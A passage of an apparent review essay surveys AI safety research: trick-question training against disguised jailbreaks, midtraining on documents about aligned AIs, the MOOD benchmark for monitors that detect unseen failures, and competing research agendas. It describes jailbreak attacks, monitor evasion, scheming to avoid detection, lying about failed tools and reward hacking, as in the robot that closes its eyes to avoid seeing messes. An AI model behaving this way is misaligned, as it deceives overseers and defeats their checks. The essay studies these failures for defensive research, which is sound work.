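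The evidence has gaps. The researchers ran each setup only once. They left 681 safety-related questions in the training data and did not test training without them. They also did not apply the same correction method to ordinary questions, so the method may account for some of the gain. After safety training, the models that had trained on trick questions refused harmless requests up to 2 percentage points more often. When Wang and colleagues added trick questions to a stronger safety method, the average rate fell only from 17.4% to 15.1%, and it rose in two of nine comparisons.

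Their theory describes when such training should transfer. It treats the model's internal representation of a prompt as the sum of a part that depends on its meaning and a part that depends on its surface, such as wording and framing. A disguise changes the surface and leaves the meaning alone. The average shift $D$ that the disguise causes in the representation then satisfies

$$D\le\rho\left[\frac{\cos\alpha}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal E}{\mu}}+L\sin\alpha\right]$$

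$\rho$ is the size of the surface change, and $\mathcal E$ is the model's error in recovering the meaning of trick questions. The constants $\kappa$ and $\mu$ measure how much the surface and the meaning vary in training. The angle $\alpha$ is 0 if the trick questions vary the surface in all the ways the disguise does, and 90 degrees if there is no overlap. $L$ is the model's sensitivity to surface changes the trick questions do not cover.

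Suppose $\rho=1$, $L=2$ and the factor multiplying $\cos\alpha$ is 0.1. With full overlap, the bound is 0.1. At 30 degrees, where the trick questions cover three quarters of the squared surface change, the bound rises to about 1.09. Training on trick questions reduces $\mathcal E$ but does not control $L$, so the theory guarantees little unless the overlap is nearly complete. The covered directions act as an uncertainty set, and the researchers did not measure whether real disguises fall inside it.

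The models' written reasoning only partly fits this explanation. Among models with safety training, those also trained on trick questions were no better at working out what disguised requests were asking for. But they began following a safety rule before any harmful planning about 15 percentage points more often. The models had usually interpreted the request correctly already, so the improvement looks more like getting better at resolving competing objectives than at recognizing unfamiliar forms.

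### Better moral judgement and weaker resistance to attack

Training can also improve behaviour on new questions while making attacks more successful. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) trained four models with two methods on the same 251,334 human judgements of everyday actions. One method, DPO, taught the models to state the judgement people had given. The other changed only the models' internal representations. If people's judgements placed action $i$ closer to action $j$ than to action $k$, training made the model's representation of $i$ more similar to that of $j$ than that of $k$.

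DPO raised accuracy on held-out judgements to between 69% and 78%, and it raised all four models' scores on two English tests of moral reasoning that differed from the training data. But it also made every model easier to attack. Qwen3-8B's attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of attacks, rose from 26.2% to 37.6%. Training the representations lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 14.7% and reduced attack success in the other three models too, but had mixed effects on the English moral tests. DPO's gains did not extend to a Chinese test of values, where it lowered all four models' scores while training the representations raised them.

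The comparison shows that the same training can move resistance to attack and moral judgement in opposite directions. It is weaker evidence about safety training, because stating a moral judgement is a different skill from refusing a request. DPO may have made the models more likely to answer any question. Only part of the benefit of training the representations came from the human judgements. When Li and colleagues assigned the judgements to actions at random, attack success still fell in all four models, by between a fifth and two thirds as much as with the original judgements. In the three Qwen3 models, part of the gain came with more refusals of harmless requests.

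### Whether the tests can tell the properties apart

Staged training lowered both harmful answers to new requests and the success of attacks, but the second result partly follows from the first. An attack counts as successful even if the model would have answered the plain request. Let $p$ be the share of harmful requests that a model answers when someone asks plainly, and $a$ the share of its refusals that the attack overturns. If the attack never causes a refusal, its success rate is

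$$q=p+(1-p)\,a$$

Standard DPO had $p=23.5\%$ and $q=37.4\%$, which gives $a\approx18\%$. Staged training had $p=9.9\%$ and $q=20.9\%$, which gives $a\approx12\%$. If $a$ had stayed at 18%, attack success would still have fallen to about 26%. By this estimate, two thirds of the improvement came from refusing more plain requests and one third from refusals that are harder to overturn. The estimate is rough because the attacks used different requests from the plain tests. Measuring $a$ properly would require sending the same requests with and without the attack.

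The trick-question study had suitable material in Strata-Sword's 200 plain requests and 500 disguised ones, but its main results combine them. The disguised requests were hostile, and they were also unfamiliar because the safety training contained nothing like them. An experimenter could separate the effects of hostility and unfamiliarity by adding one kind of disguise to the training data and comparing failures on it with failures on a kind left out. Unfamiliarity could not explain failures on the kind included in training.

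The attacks in both studies were also weaker than the worst case. The trick-question study used fixed sets of prompts, which do not adapt to the model being tested. Three of the five attacks on the staged models adapted to each model, but they covered only 40 requests and searched for a limited time.

### How far midtraining carries over

Other researchers try to influence behaviour in new situations before safety training begins. One method, alignment midtraining, trains a model on documents about how AI systems should behave, after general pretraining and before fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that training on documents about misbehaving AIs made models behave worse, and that documents about well-behaved AIs might make them behave better.

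OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the idea on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One version was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the aligned action, another on the same number about AIs that choose the misaligned one, and a third on neither set. All three then received training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

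The effect faded as the tests became less like the documents. On multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs did best and the one trained on documents about misaligned AIs did worst. The gap was smaller on questions based on a textbook. In most chat tests, the two kinds of document gave similar results, at least as good as those with no documents. On one benchmark of concern for human well-being, the documents about misaligned AIs worked better. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three versions did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may simply make the topic of alignment more prominent to the model.

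The study used one type of document and perhaps too few of them. It also left out safety training, so it could not show whether midtraining helps later training to generalize. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models that assign ships to trade routes in a fictional world. The researchers midtrained the models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice.

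When the charter and profit later conflicted, one model followed the charter 90% of the time. The fine-tuning data had not shown which should take priority, the kind of ambiguity that leads to goal misgeneralization, but midtraining had settled it. When 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) favoured profit, however, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change.

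The effect of midtraining also carried over only partly to rules that fine-tuning did not demonstrate. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of five of the seven rules and tested them on the other two. Midtraining on the charter raised compliance with those two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone following them. Baines and colleagues tested public methods and caution that AI companies may use better ones.

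### Monitoring for failures that nobody anticipated

If safety training will always miss some situations, developers can add a monitor that reads conversations and flags unsafe ones. Testing existing monitors on unforeseen failures is difficult, because they were trained on large safety datasets that may already include those failures. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* with a benchmark called MOOD. They train their own monitors on a dataset that leaves out seven kinds of failure, then test them on those seven.

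The main training set has about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. A judge model checked samples from the training and test sets for the property that defines each failure. It usually found that property in under 1% of the sampled training conversations, and most of those matches were the judge's errors. The models' pretraining data may still have included such failures, but without labels marking them as unsafe.

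The basic monitor is a safety classifier. The researchers set its threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, then measured its recall, the share of unsafe conversations it flags. In one test set, the assistant tells the user that a software tool worked when it had failed. In training, tools had always worked and the conversations were safe, so the classifier had learned to treat such conversations as safe. Its recall on this test set was 0.6%.

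Feng and colleagues therefore added detectors of unfamiliar conversations. One measures how far a conversation's internal representation $v$ is from those of safe training conversations, which have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

$$d(v)=\sqrt{(v-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu)}$$

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each feature normally varies. A deviation of 5 counts as 5 for a feature with a standard deviation of 1 but as 0.5 for one with a standard deviation of 10. The other detector uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a model trained on safe conversations. The combined monitor adds a weighted detector score to the classifier's score. The researchers chose the largest weight that did not reduce recall on familiar failures, so the unseen failures did not influence the choice.

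These are the recall rates, in percent, for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a model from Google:

| Kind of failure | Classifier | With distance | With distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
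| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average | 38.8 | 44.8 | 45.7 |

The distance detector raised average recall across familiar and unseen failures from 39% to 45%, and adding perplexity raised it slightly further. On the seven unseen kinds of failure alone, recall rose from 31% to 38% with the distance detector and to 39% with both. In another family of models, a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier with a detector did at least as well as a classifier about 20 times its size without one.

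With both detectors, recall rose by 24 points on jailbreaks but by an average of only 5 on the other six kinds of new failure, three of which remained almost undetected. Perplexity is an average over the whole conversation, so a single false statement about a tool barely changes it. The jailbreaks came from existing collections, and nobody had designed them to resemble familiar inputs. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to design such jailbreaks, so the 24-point gain is evidence of generalization to unfamiliar attacks more than of adversarial robustness.

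Unfamiliar conversations are often harmless. The monitor with the distance detector flagged 98.4% of safe conversations translated into Swahili. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's data cut this rate to 7.6% without lowering average recall. Developers can correct such false alarms once they notice them, but every new language or topic might need the same fix.

The researchers also tested whether more varied training data would make detectors unnecessary. For each kind of failure, they trained one classifier on the other six kinds together and compared it with six classifiers, each trained on one of those kinds. They counted a failure as caught by the six if any of them flagged it. If variety itself helps, the single classifier should do better. It did much better on hidden tool use and scheming, but caught about the same share as the six on most of the other kinds.

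## Proposals for dividing up alignment research

Published agendas for AI safety research seldom use robustness, constraint satisfaction and out-of-distribution generalization as their headings. One influential agenda groups problems by what caused an accident, and another by what kind of protection a method gives. A more recent agenda treats most failures as poor generalization. Each agenda classifies the three properties differently.

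### Sorting by cause and by kind of protection

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sorts accidents into three groups by where the design went wrong. The designer may have chosen the wrong objective, may have the right one but be unable to check it often enough, or may have the right one but a system that learns from too little or badly chosen data. Safe exploration and distributional shift both belong to the third group, but the paper lists them as separate problems. For an office-cleaning robot, safe exploration means not putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out ways to mop. Robustness to distributional shift means not using office cleaning methods on a factory floor where they are dangerous. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, also lists the two separately, and defines safe exploration as respecting safety constraints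 during initial learning as well as in normal operation.

Constraints also appear under the heading of wrong objectives. A robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase in its path. Amodei and colleagues suggest that the designer wanted the robot to move the box subject to common-sense constraints, but nobody can list every object that matters. A constrained Markov decision process assumes that someone has already specified the cost, so it covers how to obey a limit but not how to work out what to limit. The 2016 agenda mostly leaves out attacks, which it assigns to the separate field of security.

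*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) covers attacks and divides the research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, which concerns the software and institutions around an AI system. It illustrates the division with a wet floor, where the risk depends on how common the hazard is, how many people are exposed to it and how badly it hurts them. A fan that dries the floor represents systemic safety, a warning sign represents monitoring, and a young person's ability to survive a fall represents robustness. Alignment makes the AI system itself less hazardous.

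This agenda groups attacks and rare natural events under robustness, and puts obeying constraints under alignment. The 2016 agenda instead grouped safe exploration with distributional shift and left out attacks. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reasonably describes the two lists as complementary, but they group the three properties differently.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that researchers might unify adversarial robustness with robustness to rare events, since a system built for the worst case may also withstand unusual accidents. But in their own table of hazards, the two overlap only in reducing known unknowns. They list rare-event robustness as also reducing unknown unknowns, emergent hazards and long-tail events, and adversarial robustness as also reducing attacks and deception. The experiments on image classifiers were also discouraging, because adversarial training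 helped mainly with shifts that resemble attacks.

### Misalignment as misgeneralization

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut starts from the argument that bad behaviour after deployment probably comes from a difference between the training and deployment environments, since developers presumably would not deploy a system that behaved badly in training. This covers both an X-ray classifier that does worse at a new hospital and jailbreaks, which Plaut calls an adversarial kind of distribution shift.

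Plaut extends the argument to misalignment, including what others call inner alignment. Plaut proposes defining alignment by an agent's behaviour rather than by the usual criterion, its internal goal, which nobody can observe directly and which may not even be a coherent concept. Under this definition, an agent that acts aligned in a situation is aligned in that situation, and researchers can test whether the behaviour carries over to other situations. An agent that behaves well only under supervision fails when the supervision ends. Plaut still sees value in talking about goals, because an agent that tries to be safe and fails differs from one that doesn't try.

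Training data cannot determine the right action in every new situation. Suppose a robot learns to make coffee on a counter that is always clear, and then finds a vase on it. Nothing in its training data indicates whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral.

One response is to broaden the training data for alignment. Developers could generate scenarios in which a model has a chance to evade human control or change its goals, and tell it directly which choices are right. They could also vary details that should not matter, such as the setting and the length of the conversation, so that the model learns to ignore them. But dramatic scenarios may look like tests, and a model could learn to behave well only when it suspects it is being tested. Plaut expects more varied training to help but not to be enough, because new kinds of situations will keep arising after the model is trained.

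Plaut therefore also proposes that an agent should notice when it is in an unfamiliar situation and then ask for help or do something safe. Plaut and collaborators tested this in CoinRun, the game in which agents run past a coin to the end of the level. When an agent asked for help, a mentor took over for the rest of the level. Two simple rules worked best. Under one, the agent asks for help when no action has a high enough probability. Under the other, it asks with a fixed probability at every step, so agents that spend longer on a level are more likely to ask. With a 1% chance per step, an agent that finishes in 50 steps has a 39% chance of asking, and one still playing after 500 steps has almost certainly asked.

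More sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level. Plaut suggests that a small coin in a new place is a subtler change than those detectors usually face. The fixed-probability rule also depends on the wrong goal being harmless, because waiting for an agent to take too long doesn't prevent any damage it does in the meantime.

A misaligned agent might also avoid asking for help. Plaut replies that caution is meant to be part of training, not a way to catch a misaligned agent afterwards. If developers can make the agent uncertain about its own objective, it has a reason to ask for help.

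### How far one set of methods reaches

Robey's thesis on perturbed images, new domains and jailbreaks shows how widely one set of methods can be applied. Its first two parts rely heavily on constrained optimization, including the semi-infinite method for adversarial training and model-based domain generalization.

Another chapter connects these two parts more directly. Suppose a generative network $G$ has learned how fog changes photographs, so that $G(x,z)$ is the image $x$ with fog that depends on a vector $z$. Fog can change every pixel by a lot, but the vectors of length at most $\delta$ still form a simple ball. To prove that a classifier $f$ gives the right label $y$ in all of this fog, one can treat the two networks as a single network and check that

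$$\|z\|\le\delta\;\Longrightarrow\; f(G(x,z))=y$$

Robustness to a natural shift such as fog reduces to robustness within a ball, the same kind of property that researchers certify against small attacks on a classifier. Here the ball contains descriptions of the fog instead of changes to pixels.

The reduction is exact, but most existing tools assume piecewise-linear networks, whereas image generators usually end in S-shaped functions. A small CIFAR-10 image needs 3,072 of these, one for each pixel value. The chapter's method encloses each curve in a region with straight edges, which may produce false counterexamples, and tightens the regions only where one turns up. Robustly trained networks tended to get stronger certificates against the learned shifts, which is some evidence that robust training transfers to them. The certificates cover only the fog that $G$ can produce, which may differ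 from real fog.

The third part, on jailbreaks, uses other methods. PAIR is an attack in which one language model writes a jailbreak and revises it based on the target's answers. SmoothLLM is a defence that randomly changes several copies of a prompt and returns an answer consistent with most of the responses. It resembles randomized smoothing, an earlier defence for image classifiers. JailbreakBench is a benchmark with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. None of the three involves training a model under constraints.

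This is probably because the constrained methods need a set of changes that preserve the right answer and that an algorithm can search efficiently. No formula describes every prompt that asks for the same harmful thing, and gradients are harder to use on text because it changes in discrete steps. Failure is also harder to measure than in image classification, where a label is either right or wrong. Someone has to judge whether an answer is harmful, and the thesis compares six automatic judges with the majority vote of three experts.

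Constrained learning has been applied to language models in another way. Ribeiro, a co-author of the semi-infinite method, also co-wrote the study that set a separate refusal limit for every unsafe training prompt. That study constrains the model's answers on a fixed list of prompts and omits the search for the worst input, which the semi-infinite method was designed to handle.

### One agenda or several

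Shared mathematics is one reason to combine the work. In the fog example, researchers who study weather can use methods that others developed for attacks. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* that such links are common, and that some kinds of shift and some safety issues reduce to each other.

One of the paper's links is between covariate shift and data pruning, which means choosing a small part of a dataset that trains a model nearly as well as the whole. In both cases a model learns from one distribution of inputs and has to do well on another. But developers choose which data to prune and can't choose how the world will change, so the link is closer to a similarity in structure than to a strict reduction of one problem to the other. The paper counts data pruning as a safety topic because cheaper training lets more researchers examine AI systems,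 which it calls AI democracy. Its other safety categories are security, fairness and trustworthiness, so its conclusions do not directly concern keeping an agent's harm within a limit. The paper also criticizes earlier work for treating distribution shift and safety as single concepts, which is a reason to divide them more finely before looking for links.

Those who prefer several agendas can argue that the threats differ. Suppose a car misreads signs with a pattern that occurs naturally on one sign in a million. This barely affects average risk, but a vandal who discovers the pattern can paint it on every sign in a city. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction between natural shifts, which cause silent failures, and adversarial ones, which allow targeted exploitation. It concludes that robustness is often necessary for safety but not sufficient.

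But the two threats can combine. Hendrycks and colleagues note that attackers could create unusual events or strike during them, and many jailbreaks work because the model never learned to refuse a request in that form. Separate teams might each leave such a case to the other. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that instructions hidden in an agent's input can affect its consistency, robustness, predictability and safety at once, so specialists in attacks have to measure much of what everyone else measures. A shared benchmark would save them some of this work. MOOD, the benchmark for safety monitors, already includes jailbreaks alongside failures that involve no attacker.

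Data is harder to share. Researchers can generate attacks on images using only the training set. To test a model in a new city, they need data from that city or a good simulator, and to enforce a limit on harm, they need someone to measure the harm. A joint project could collect all of this for the same systems, but each kind of data would still need its own experts and budget.

Guarantees may not carry over either. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) argues that the relation between a task and its safe execution can be inherently more complex than the relation between the task and its execution alone. For example, the shortest route for moving a box depends on where the box is and where it should go, while a safe route also depends on any breakable objects nearby. An agent may therefore learn to do new tasks before it learns to do them safely. The paper calls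 for treating the generalization of safety as a distinct problem. But it suggests learning representations that simplify the relation between tasks and safety requirements, and OOD generalization researchers already study how to learn useful representations, so the problem may not need its own research community even if it is distinct.

### Failures that none of the three covers

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the measure of success. Suppose the cleaning robot loses a point for every mess it sees at the end of the day. If it cleans eight of ten messes, it scores $-2$, but if it closes its eyes, it scores 0. It learns in training to close its eyes, and keeps doing so in tests and after deployment. No attacker has changed its inputs, the distribution is the same and its measured performance is perfect. A limit on visible damage would not help, because the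 robot would not see the damage either.

Parts of the problem resemble the three properties. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that if the reward comes from a neural network, an agent that maximizes it has the same incentive as an attacker to find inputs the network gets wrong. They therefore want reward models to be adversarially robust. Amodei and colleagues had also suggested adversarial training for reward models, but warned that it would address only some cases. For instance, the robot with closed eyes exploits no error in a network, since the reward correctly counts the messes the robot sees.

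Other cases look more like distribution shift. An office may normally be cleaner when the robot uses more bleach, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain. The correlation breaks because the robot is optimizing bleach use. The shift affects the measure of success and happens during training, so testing the finished robot in new offices with the same measure would not reveal it.

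Plaut excludes failures that also occur in training, whether developers noticed and accepted them or missed them because they were rare. Plaut also excludes most privacy problems, and harm from interactions between agents that are each safe on their own. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents that pass separate safety tests can still produce an unsafe result together. Suppose a thousand home batteries each charge at two in the morning, when electricity is cheapest. Each stays within its own limit, but together they could overload the local grid.

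A deeper difficulty is that trainers may not recognize aligned behaviour even in training, and Plaut's argument starts from the hope that the system behaved well there. Amodei and colleagues give the example of an office-cleaning robot. The best measure of its work might be how satisfied its user would be after inspecting the office for hours, but nobody can do that for every training example. Developers instead use signals that are easier to check, such as whether the user looks happy or any dirt is visible, and these would reward the robot for sweeping the mess under a rug. *Understanding and controlling LLM generalization* similarly argues that reward hacking and scheming are hard to select against by looking at behaviour.

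Caution offers little protection here if the agent is in a familiar situation and has no doubts. An agent uncertain about its objective might still ask for a thorough inspection. Amodei and colleagues propose something close to this, in which the agent sees its true reward only occasionally and learns which easily observed signals predict it. The agent would then have less reason to hide the mess, because doing so would make the user's reaction a worse guide to the true reward.

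### What each division would change in practice

None of these agendas sets out reporting rules for the whole field, but they imply different ones.

| Division | What a benchmark reports | Baselines a paper includes | What a safety claim states |
|---|---|---|---|
| By cause of accident | Harm during learning and after deployment | Other methods aimed at the same cause | How often people checked the true objective |
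| By kind of protection | Separate scores for attacks, rare events and monitoring | The best method of the same kind | Which hazards each layer of protection covers |
| By generalization, with caution | Performance at each rate of asking for help | Asking at random | When the agent asks, and what it does until help arrives |
| One agenda for the three properties | Attacks, shifts and violations for the same model | The best method for each property | The uncertainty set, the limit, and why both suit the deployment |

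Studying these problems under a single research agenda would not justify combining their results into a single score. In Li and colleagues' tests, the classifier built for corrupted images had almost no resistance to attack, but it still averaged 60% over ordinary, shifted and attacked images. The adversarially trained network averaged 66%, so a single score makes the two look similar.

Some benchmarks already separate attacks from other failures. *AgentCanary* (2026) has a set of tasks with no attacker, in which an ordinary request is ambiguous, urgent or hard to undo, and the agent should stop or ask instead of guessing. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tested robustness with reworded prompts, and recommends also varying the tools, the environment and user behavior. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that benchmarks should treat distribution shift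 as a safety concern and not only as a loss of performance. Under that rule, a driving model's errors in a new city would belong in its safety report.

The choice of baselines can change a paper's conclusion. In CoinRun, comparing the sophisticated detectors only with each other would have hidden that they did no better than chance. Under a combined agenda, a paper on adversarial training would also have to test its model against methods designed for new domains. That would expose trade-offs, but it would take more resources and could discourage work on narrow problems.

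Amodei and colleagues borrow the idea of a contract from software engineering to describe safety claims. Most machine-learning systems have an unstated contract that they work only if the training and test distributions are identical, a condition that is rarely met and hard to check. A useful claim would replace this with weaker conditions that people can check. Stating the distance between the old and new distributions would not be enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that catastrophe risk does not always rise with this distance, because a change confined to a few rare cases can matter most. A claim about a car would therefore have to say which roads, weather and attacks it covers, and how often the car may break the speed limit under those conditions.
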